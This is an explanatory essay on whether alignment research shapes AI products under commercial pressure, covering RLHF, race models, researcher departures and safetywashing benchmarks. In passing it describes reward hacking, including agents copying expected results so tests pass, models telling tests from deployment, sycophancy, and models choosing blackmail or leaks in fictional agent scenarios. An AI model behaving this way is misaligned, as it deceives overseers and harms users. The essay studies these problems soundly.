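# Does alignment research matter when commercial incentives shape how AI is deployed?

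## Alignment research, product decisions and the incentives between them

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them and detecting when they don't. Much of it is done at companies that sell access to those systems and need revenue, users and speed. Observers disagree about how this affects the research. Some think market forces determine what a company releases, whatever its researchers find. Others think customers reward the research by paying for well-behaved systems. A third view is that commercial pressure helps make systems misbehave, so it is one of the problems alignment research has to solve.

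The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that those intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These groups can want different things from the same product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a business that builds on a language model and wants it to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want.

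### What alignment research includes

Some alignment research is about training methods, which shape a model's behaviour directly. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred.

RLHF depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is harder for a long proof or a large piece of software than for a polite reply. A second line of research therefore looks for ways to oversee work that humans struggle to check. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes debate as one such method. Two copies of an AI system argue and criticise each other's reasoning, and a human judge decides between them. A judge who would have missed an error in a forty-page legal analysis may well recognise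 it once one copy points to the paragraph.

Interpretability research tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people can use. If a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim, an interpretability researcher would look for signs that the model internally represented the claim as false, because that problem needs a different fix from ignorance. Bengio and colleagues warn that interpretability tools are still unreliable, since they rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

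Evaluations test a model from the outside. In a simple test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests, researchers ask a model the same factual question with and without a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. Other evaluations measure dangerous capabilities. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is strictly a question of misuse, which Delaney and colleagues put under the broader heading of "safe AI development", but both kinds of result are relevant to deciding whether to release a model.

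### From a trained model to a product

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning a huge amount of data, much of it from the internet. Research can affect this stage by showing how to filter the data so that a model doesn't acquire dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. Commercial interests also affect it, since companies treat their datasets as assets and usually disclose little about them.

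In pretraining, the model learns patterns from this data, typically by predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that is fluent but has no particular disposition to help anyone. Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

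Post-training turns a base model into something like an assistant, and developers use it to pursue both research and commercial goals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting model. A researcher can propose a new signal or show that an old one is misleading, while a team responsible for growth has an obvious interest in the signal that measures whether users like the answers.

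The developer then builds a product around the model, with an interface, memory, web access, standing instructions and filters that block harmful requests or answers. These additions can change behaviour without retraining.

OpenAI described evaluating its models with fixed test sets for mathematics, coding and conversation, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and safety tests. As of spring 2025, only some of these could stop a launch. The blocking tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, whereas OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress. The company could therefore measure an alignment problem without that result being able to delay a product.

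A candidate model that passes earlier tests goes to an A/B test, in which a small group of users receives the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These are largely commercial measurements, although a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. For one update in April 2025, results from the test sets and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its deployment process.

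Monitoring after release caught what the earlier steps had missed, and there are general reasons to expect this. Bengio and colleagues report that performance in tests does not reliably predict behaviour in use, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment. Companies can also deploy a model internally, before or instead of selling it, and outsiders see very little of that use. Some developers publish release gates, conditions that a model must meet before it moves to the next step.

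### How RLHF works

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI, uses the classic form of the method. They made a starting model by fine-tuning the base model GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, on demonstration answers that about 40 contractors wrote.

Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking produced several pairwise comparisons: six for four answers and 36 for nine.

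The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, an assumption that *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) also adopts for its analysis. Under it, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

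P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, it gives the person's actual choice a 73% probability, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training therefore makes the reward model imitate the contractors' judgement, though imperfectly. It predicted the choices of contractors whose data it had not seen about 70% of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

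In the last step the starting model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is, on average,

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of 2.3 × β. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without this penalty, the model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes and drift towards answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward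 hacking. The penalty also helps preserve the model's command of language.

Developers have since modified RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of a family of methods, some of which learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model. In other variants, an AI system makes the comparisons using written principles.

The mathematics doesn't determine what "preferred" should mean, so a company could use the same three steps to make a model more honest or more flattering. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the contractors' instructions and took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers. During training they prioritized helpfulness, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

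InstructGPT was a clear success as a product. Contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its safety record was more mixed. The researchers found no significant improvement on bias, and in most cases the model followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

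The method also took relatively little computing. The final training of the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total calculation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. But performance fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) also uses the term narrowly, for a decline on other language tasks that accompanies better preference scores. More broadly, the alignment tax includes any loss of performance a safety measure causes and any extra computing, money or time it requires. The InstructGPT team removed much of the loss, though not all of it, by mixing some of the original pretraining into the last stage of training. They gave a commercial reason for caring about the tax, which was that a technique with a high one might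 never be adopted.

### Commercial incentives and the adoption condition

Companies have commercial incentives to increase revenue, gain users, move faster than rivals, protect their reputations and limit legal costs. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, as they have since 2020. Developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A developer that delays a release by a few weeks for further testing risks losing some of that market to a rival that does not wait.

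Some of these incentives favor safety. Delaney and colleagues name reputation, regulation and usefulness as reasons for companies to do safety research. But many harms are externalities, which fall on people other than the company that causes them. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers most of the harm, and it is often unclear whether the law will hold the developer liable for any of it.

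A simple inequality brings these considerations together. It is an illustrative model, and no company is known to decide by it. A profit-seeking company adopts a safety measure if

u + s × Δp × H > C

where u is the value that the measure adds to the product, s is the share of the harm that the company itself would bear, Δp is the fall in the probability of the harm, H is the size of the harm in money and C is the cost of the measure. C is the alignment tax in its broad sense, with lost performance and lost time included.

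Suppose a measure lowers the probability of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point (Δp = 0.01, H = $10 billion), which prevents $100 million of expected harm. The measure costs $40 million, the company would bear a tenth of any harm (s = 0.1), and customers would not notice the measure (u = 0). The company would spend $40 million to gain $10 million, so it declines, although society as a whole would have been $60 million better off. A large enough change in s, u or the cost would reverse the choice.

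| Case | u | s × Δp × H | C | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0 | $10 million | $40 million | Declines |
| C falls to $8 million | $0 | $10 million | $8 million | Adopts |
| s rises to 0.5 | $0 | $50 million | $40 million | Adopts |
| u rises to $35 million | $35 million | $10 million | $40 million | Adopts |

The break-even points are a cost of $10 million, a share s of 0.4 or an added product value u of $30 million. Researchers can make a technique cheaper, as the InstructGPT team did. They have less influence over s, which depends mostly on courts, regulators and public opinion. RLHF had a high u from the beginning, which largely explains why companies adopted it. Evaluations do not change the danger itself, but they can change the company's estimate of Δp or H, and the company has to base its decision on those estimates.

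The model simplifies a good deal. Nobody can reliably estimate Δp for the gravest risks. C depends on competitors, since a delay costs little if everyone delays. s isn't really a constant either, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. However strict the law, a firm worth $100 billion could bear at most a tenth of a $1 trillion disaster. The model also omits the values of founders and staff. Delaney and colleagues accept that these may lead a company to do more safety research than its incentives would suggest, but they doubt that anyone can predict which research, and they expect profit to have more influence as the stakes grow.

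### Three senses of "relevant"

People who argue over whether alignment research is relevant often have different questions in mind. One is whether companies adopt it, and by that standard RLHF is extremely relevant.

Commercial adoption of alignment research does little to prove that the research addresses the right problem. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* presents RLHF as almost exactly suited to building better products, and calls much alignment work "product development in disguise". On that view, RLHF's success with customers shows that it solved their problem, while preventing large-scale harm remains a separate task. Research can also address a real problem without influencing product decisions. OpenAI's work on emotional reliance concerned a real danger in the spring of 2025, but the process that approved the April update did not include it.

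Research matters in the last sense if it changes the outcome. A company may adopt a sound measure that it would have developed anyway for commercial reasons, or one whose benefit disappears when a less careful rival takes its customers. In the inequality, adoption depends on whether the left side exceeds the right, while the choice of problem depends on whether H measures the harm that matters most. The outcome changes if Δp is still above zero after subtracting everything that the company and its rivals would have done without the research. This is by far the hardest of these questions to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

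## The case that markets make alignment research irrelevant

People who think markets make alignment research irrelevant disagree about how this happens. Some say companies ignore the research because nothing obliges them to act on it, and a company that spends money and time doing so may lose to a faster rival. Others say companies fund the research and use the results, but steer it towards problems whose solutions help sell a product.

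The two diagnoses call for opposite remedies. If companies ignore good alignment research, getting more of it into their products would help. But if the problem is that companies absorb the research, its presence in their products is a sign of the problem, and a company could adopt everything its alignment team produced and be no less likely to cause a disaster.

### Research that companies ignore

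A researcher who finds a danger in a model still has to persuade someone with authority over the release. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests for deception could not block a launch. The person who decides must also weigh the finding against the cost of acting on it. If a rival is close behind and the leader takes most of the market, the sales lost to a delay can raise that cost, C in the adoption condition, above almost any benefit.

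*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

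A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the skill gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by skimping on precautions.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it is, or how capable the others are. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth the safety level times e, so the expected gain is ε × safety × e / μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the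 gain equals the cost, at

safety = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this figure is 1 or more. The probability of a disaster is 1 minus the safety level.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams settle on 0.2 and run an 80% risk. No team in the model wants this outcome. The teams neglect safety even though they would lose everything they were racing for in a disaster, whereas a company in the adoption condition neglects it because most of the harm falls on other people.

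Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster at μ = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

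Lower enmity helps in every row. Information makes the outcome worse, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. AI companies publish benchmark scores for each new model, so their situation is probably closer to the bottom row than the top.

Adding competitors can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

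All this is reasoning about incentives, with no data behind it. It assumes a single race with a single winner, but companies release one model after another and can withdraw a bad one, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It also leaves out customers who would refuse an unsafe product, and courts and regulators that might punish the company selling it.

Another assumption in the model is that precautions only slow developers down, and alignment research can change that. A technique that makes a system safer without slowing its developer removes the reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. So technical research still matters even in a bleak race, provided it keeps the alignment tax low.

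### Who decides how a system behaves

Markets may also determine an AI system's values. Companies that don't give customers what they want usually lose them to companies that do, and the law limits what any of them can sell. Both constraints shape today's chatbots, and there is no obvious point at which they would stop applying as systems become more capable. If they don't stop, the values of a developer's staff will have fairly little influence on its products. Anyone who wants AI systems to behave differently would then do better to work on market structure and regulation than on the intentions of the people who build them.

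This argument is weaker if only a handful of companies can afford to train leading models, since dissatisfied customers then have few alternatives. It would fail altogether if a government took over development. It also assumes that somebody has solved the technical problem, because a company can't meet customers' demand for an honest system unless it knows how to train for honesty.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead the alignment team at OpenAI, answers many complaints about alignment with this distinction between an ability and its use. Solving the technical problem of alignment would let a developer decide whether its system produces sexual content or comments on politics. Different developers could decide differently, customers could choose among them, and legislators could restrict the choice. If a chatbot is irritatingly timid, the fault lies in a product decision and has no bearing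 on whether the research was worth doing. Christiano worries that people will come to see alignment as making AI inoffensive. As an alignment researcher, he takes a side on only one deployment decision. He says developers should not deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't address the race model. A company may be able to make a system safer and still decide that it can't accept the delay. Christiano shows that alignment research gives companies the option of making a system safer, but people who call the research irrelevant doubt that a company under pressure will take that option.

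Some harms would occur even if every model did exactly what its developer intended. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which lead victims to a malicious website. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. A language model that writes it has no information about the website, so it can't distinguish the request from ordinary office correspondence. To prevent all phishing, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails. A model also can't determine whether an essay it is drafting is somebody's homework. Even a model that refused to write anything false could help with disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

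Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites already catch phishing, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A company can also monitor accounts, which is easier than judging single requests because hundreds of queries reveal much more about the account owner's purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why the assumption that safety is a property of models is so popular. If it were true, a company could test a model, declare it safe and release it, and everyone would know whom to blame when it failed. Commercial incentives also affect what the company looks for when it tests. It has good reason to find and correct dangerous answers, because that avoids bad press. But it has much less reason to turn its own model into the most effective hacking tool it can, since success would mean admitting that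 it was releasing something dangerous that it could not fix. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful results out of a system.

They apply the argument mainly to misuse and say that it is weaker for accidents, bias or reward hacking. They accept that a model should refuse some requests in any context, such as those for sexual images of children, and they say that aligning models is not useless. Their example of biological weapons is less convincing now. They played down the danger because the relevant information was already on the internet and the hard part was the laboratory work, but by 2025 several developers were worried enough to add safeguards. The argument is also weaker when an AI agent does a whole job by itself. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most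 of the context that a chatbot lacks.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that working out which takes care. This is hard to dispute, but the original claim is still right that a company that studies only its models will miss much of the harm people do with them.

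### What departing researchers reported

The best-known evidence that a company neglected its own alignment research comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to the problem and aimed to solve it within four years (Fortune, 2024).

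By then both leaders were resigning. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point" (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

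A few days after Leike's resignation, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. His sources were unnamed people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz's summary, they said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's budget had never come close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

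The claim about computing is specific, and OpenAI could have refuted it by publishing figures. If it is true, OpenAI did not keep a public commitment to alignment research when teams inside the company competed for scarce computing power. Leike's remark about products is a judgement about priorities. He was well placed to make it, but OpenAI's leaders could have thought the same budget reasonable.

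Departing staff are also an unusual sample of a company's researchers. Contented people tend to stay, as do some unhappy people who have reasons to keep quiet, so resignations could overstate or understate the discontent. Resignations also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Nobody knows whether the Superalignment team would have found anything useful with its full 20%, or whether OpenAI would have acted on it. The team was working on systems that did not yet exist, so its treatment is fairly weak evidence of how OpenAI tested the products it was selling in 2024.

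Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic is harder to interpret. Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, NDTV reported. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The Decoder's article *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* links this to Anthropic's need to raise billions of dollars and concludes that the company has drifted from its principles.

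Sharma was much less definite. He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, and he wrote about a series of crises besides AI. Gizmodo mocked the letter's vagueness. Sharma named no product that Anthropic had released against advice and no finding that it had ignored. He did list successes, including research on the causes of sycophancy, one of the first AI safety cases (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into production. His letter is evidence both that a senior safety researcher felt commercial or institutional pressure and that some of his team's research reached the product.

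### Research that companies absorb

Companies do use some alignment research. In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Jessica Dai asks what kind. She largely sets aside whether particular companies or researchers are sincere, a question central to much of the debate about AI risk. She accepts that most people at OpenAI are genuinely interested in the work and are not there just to get rich.

She starts from the premise that an organisation's objectives differ from those of the people in it. A company that sells AI systems needs revenue whatever its staff believe, so revenue will be at least one of the aims that shape its technical decisions. She applies this to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. People worried about OpenAI's turn towards profit founded Anthropic, but it too has customers to win and investors to satisfy.

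Her next premise is that, in practice, these companies work on what Christiano called intent alignment, where a system tries to do what a person wants. This makes the problem tractable, but it leaves open whose wishes count and what to do when someone wants something harmful. Companies fill the gap with general values such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and train their reward models to favour answers that display them.

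Dai then argues that commercial needs favour this way of filling it. Values that make a chatbot broadly useful are easier to state than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and averaging people's judgements is easier than dealing with serious disagreement between them. A company that wants to sell one model for many purposes also has a reason to keep its restrictions to a minimum and let customers adjust the rest.

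Her last premise is that the resulting methods are superficial. They reward answers that sound good, which may leave what the model has learned largely unchanged. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both produced a shy, studious "Mei" who chafed at her parents' expectations, although neither would have used a racial slur. She also points to the principles Anthropic used to train Claude, some of which were instructions to choose the answer that *implies* that the system has good intentions.

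She therefore calls this research disguised product development, and thinks it does little to prevent long-term harm. She doubts it is a coincidence that the main research directions suit products so well.

Dai allows that alignment methods may help with concrete harms, and she doesn't say that the research is easy or pointless. Nor does she want the companies to stop. She allows that a company could both build good products and prevent disasters, but given the incentives, she thinks it quite plausible that they won't manage both. She was writing about OpenAI and Anthropic as they were in 2023, and she acknowledges that many people who worry about extinction share her complaint about those companies' focus on products.

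The premise about surfaces is the hardest to reconcile with later research. Researchers pursued interpretability and tests for hidden misbehaviour because they had the same worry, and this work does not obviously make a chatbot more pleasant to use. The argument from coincidence is also weaker than it looks. A system that misunderstands instructions is both a bad product and a dangerous one, so a method that corrects this would suit customers even if its inventors had thought only about safety. InstructGPT's popularity is compatible with either explanation. Dai's argument about selection is stronger. When the research that would improve safety differs from the research that would increase sales, revenue gives a company a reason to fund the second kind, even if no one acts in bad faith.

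Christiano has defended RLHF research against this sort of criticism, and his defence does not require RLHF to solve the hard cases. Current systems already do things their designers did not want, so researchers can test techniques on them and see where the techniques fail. He thinks this practical work motivates research on more dangerous failures and keeps it grounded in evidence. He is especially interested in training systems to be honest, which he expects to become harder and more important once they make claims that people can't check. On this account, RLHF is an early step, and its commercial success is not an objection to it. But the defence depends on researchers going on to the later steps, and a company whose assistant already sells well has limited commercial reason to pay for them.

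### Whether safety scores measure safety

If companies absorb alignment research the way Dai describes, much apparent progress in safety should turn out to be ordinary progress in capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested something close to this. Its title refers to presenting improvements in general capability as improvements in safety.

Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test results that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is the same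 and −100% if it is exactly reversed. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
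| Reading questions for oversight experiments | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Equal treatment of different groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting automated attempts to get round safeguards | TAP | −42.8% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company can raise its score on those by training a larger model, which it would probably do anyway, and then report the result as a safety achievement. The preference benchmarks fit Dai's account best, because they measure what RLHF trains for and their results look much like those of general ability tests. But Ren and colleagues do not endorse her conclusion. They list the idea that alignment is merely "business alignment" among several "dubious" intuitive arguments for and against the field, and argue that such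 arguments are poor predictors of the measurements.

The other half of the results count against the claim that alignment research is redundant. The more capable chat models in the study were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Companies that only followed the market towards greater capability would have made both problems worse. Separate safety work has the most room to change the outcome in these areas, although Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark a good one.

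Whether a model appears better calibrated can depend on the measure used. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. On a general knowledge test, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer that reported the Brier score could therefore claim better calibration for a new model that was only more accurate.

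One reasonable objection to the method is that a correlation across models does not show whether a particular technique makes a given model safer. Researchers who study how people can oversee AI use hard question sets such as QuALITY in experiments, which can compare methods of oversight while holding the model fixed. Ren and colleagues reply that norms about how to use benchmarks are weak in practice. They give the example of BBQ, a bias benchmark whose creators included unambiguous questions only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that test for prejudice. Scores on the unambiguous questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety measure.

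Later work supports the warning about benchmarks but shows that more capable models don't always score better on safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other benchmarks in the same category. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The usual accuracy score on BBQ had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This is a practical problem because that score is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

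Refusal was an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which count how often a model refuses harmless ones. Safety and usefulness conflict here, and greater general capability does not settle how to balance them. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models from before and after October 2024. They also warn that safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because people mean different things by safety, not necessarily because the tests are bad.

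The evidence is thinner for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with two knowledge tests. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (correlation +0.60) but behaved worse in fictional scenarios that gave them the opportunity to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers extended the comparison to 40 models, and the uncertainty was wide enough that the difference may be chance. They ran each model only once per benchmark and describe their analyses as exploratory. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a company can rely on greater capability to make its models safer.

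Wang and colleagues also show that a single safety score can mean little. In R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. About 53% of the records are, and the headline score gives little credit for correctly judging a record safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked the same 18 models differently, so a company free to choose which result to publish could often pick one that made its product look good.

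Even an accurate benchmark may not reward what customers pay for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 could reasonably be rated less safe than GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. On such a measure, each new generation of models starts with a lower safety score, and the developer has to spend money on safeguards just to match the previous generation's score.

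## The case that the market rewards alignment

A customer who pays for an AI system usually wants it to do what they ask. A company that learns to make its systems more accurate and predictable should therefore win customers from companies that don't. On this view, nobody has to push companies to fund alignment research. In the adoption condition, u (the value that a safety measure adds to the product) is often large enough to cover the measure's cost even if the company would bear none of the harm.

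The argument can hold even if nobody at the company cares about safety, but customers must be able to tell a well-aligned system from a badly aligned one and must want the well-aligned one.

### InstructGPT as the founding case

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the paid service that lets other businesses build on its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company applied its alignment research to its product. Customers had already used a test version of the models for more than a year.

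Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts to collect demonstrations, 33,000 to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts came from people trying an early version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training.

Contractors preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers to those of the much larger GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. A customer could get some of that advantage more cheaply by putting a few well-chosen examples in front of each request to GPT-3, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when GPT-3 had that help.

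Studying what customers wanted also gave InstructGPT an advantage over models trained on academic tasks. The InstructGPT team trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard academic language tasks that other groups had used to teach models to follow instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Academic collections favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

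The improvement came with an alignment tax. The scores below are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. All are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original training data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
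| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF alone lowered the model's translation score by a third. Mixing in the original training data recovered about three quarters of the loss on translation and DROP, and all of it on SQuADv2. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, the final model scored 59.9 on SQuADv2, compared with 64.3 for GPT-3.

The researchers tried a simpler remedy on their smallest model, strengthening the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty didn't restore the lost scores, and it greatly lowered the reward model's ratings of the answers. If nobody had found the better method, customers who needed translation might have stayed with the unaligned model.

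Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was better value at the time than training larger ones. This is about as favourable as evidence for the market view could be. Still, the preferences came from paid contractors, who had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts had wanted, and the experiment didn't measure sales. The technique's whole purpose was also to produce answers people like.

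### Why agents should increase demand

If most future revenue comes from selling AI agents to businesses, commercial pressure should favour alignment more than it does in consumer chatbots. A chatbot that misunderstands a request wastes a minute of the user's time, but an agent that misunderstands one may already have sent an email or changed a database. An agent might also leak personal information, or write software that passes its tests only because the agent copied the expected results into the code, which is an example of reward hacking. A business that pays for working software has good reason to object to this, and it gains nothing from an agent that is charming or hard to stop talking to.

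Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails a quarter of the time and the employee then does the job from scratch, the average task takes 35 minutes and the agent saves 25. Cutting the failure rate to 5% raises the saving to 37 minutes. The employer can save nearly the whole hour only by trusting the agent enough to stop checking. This makes an agent that people can safely leave alone worth much more than one that is usually right but still needs checking.

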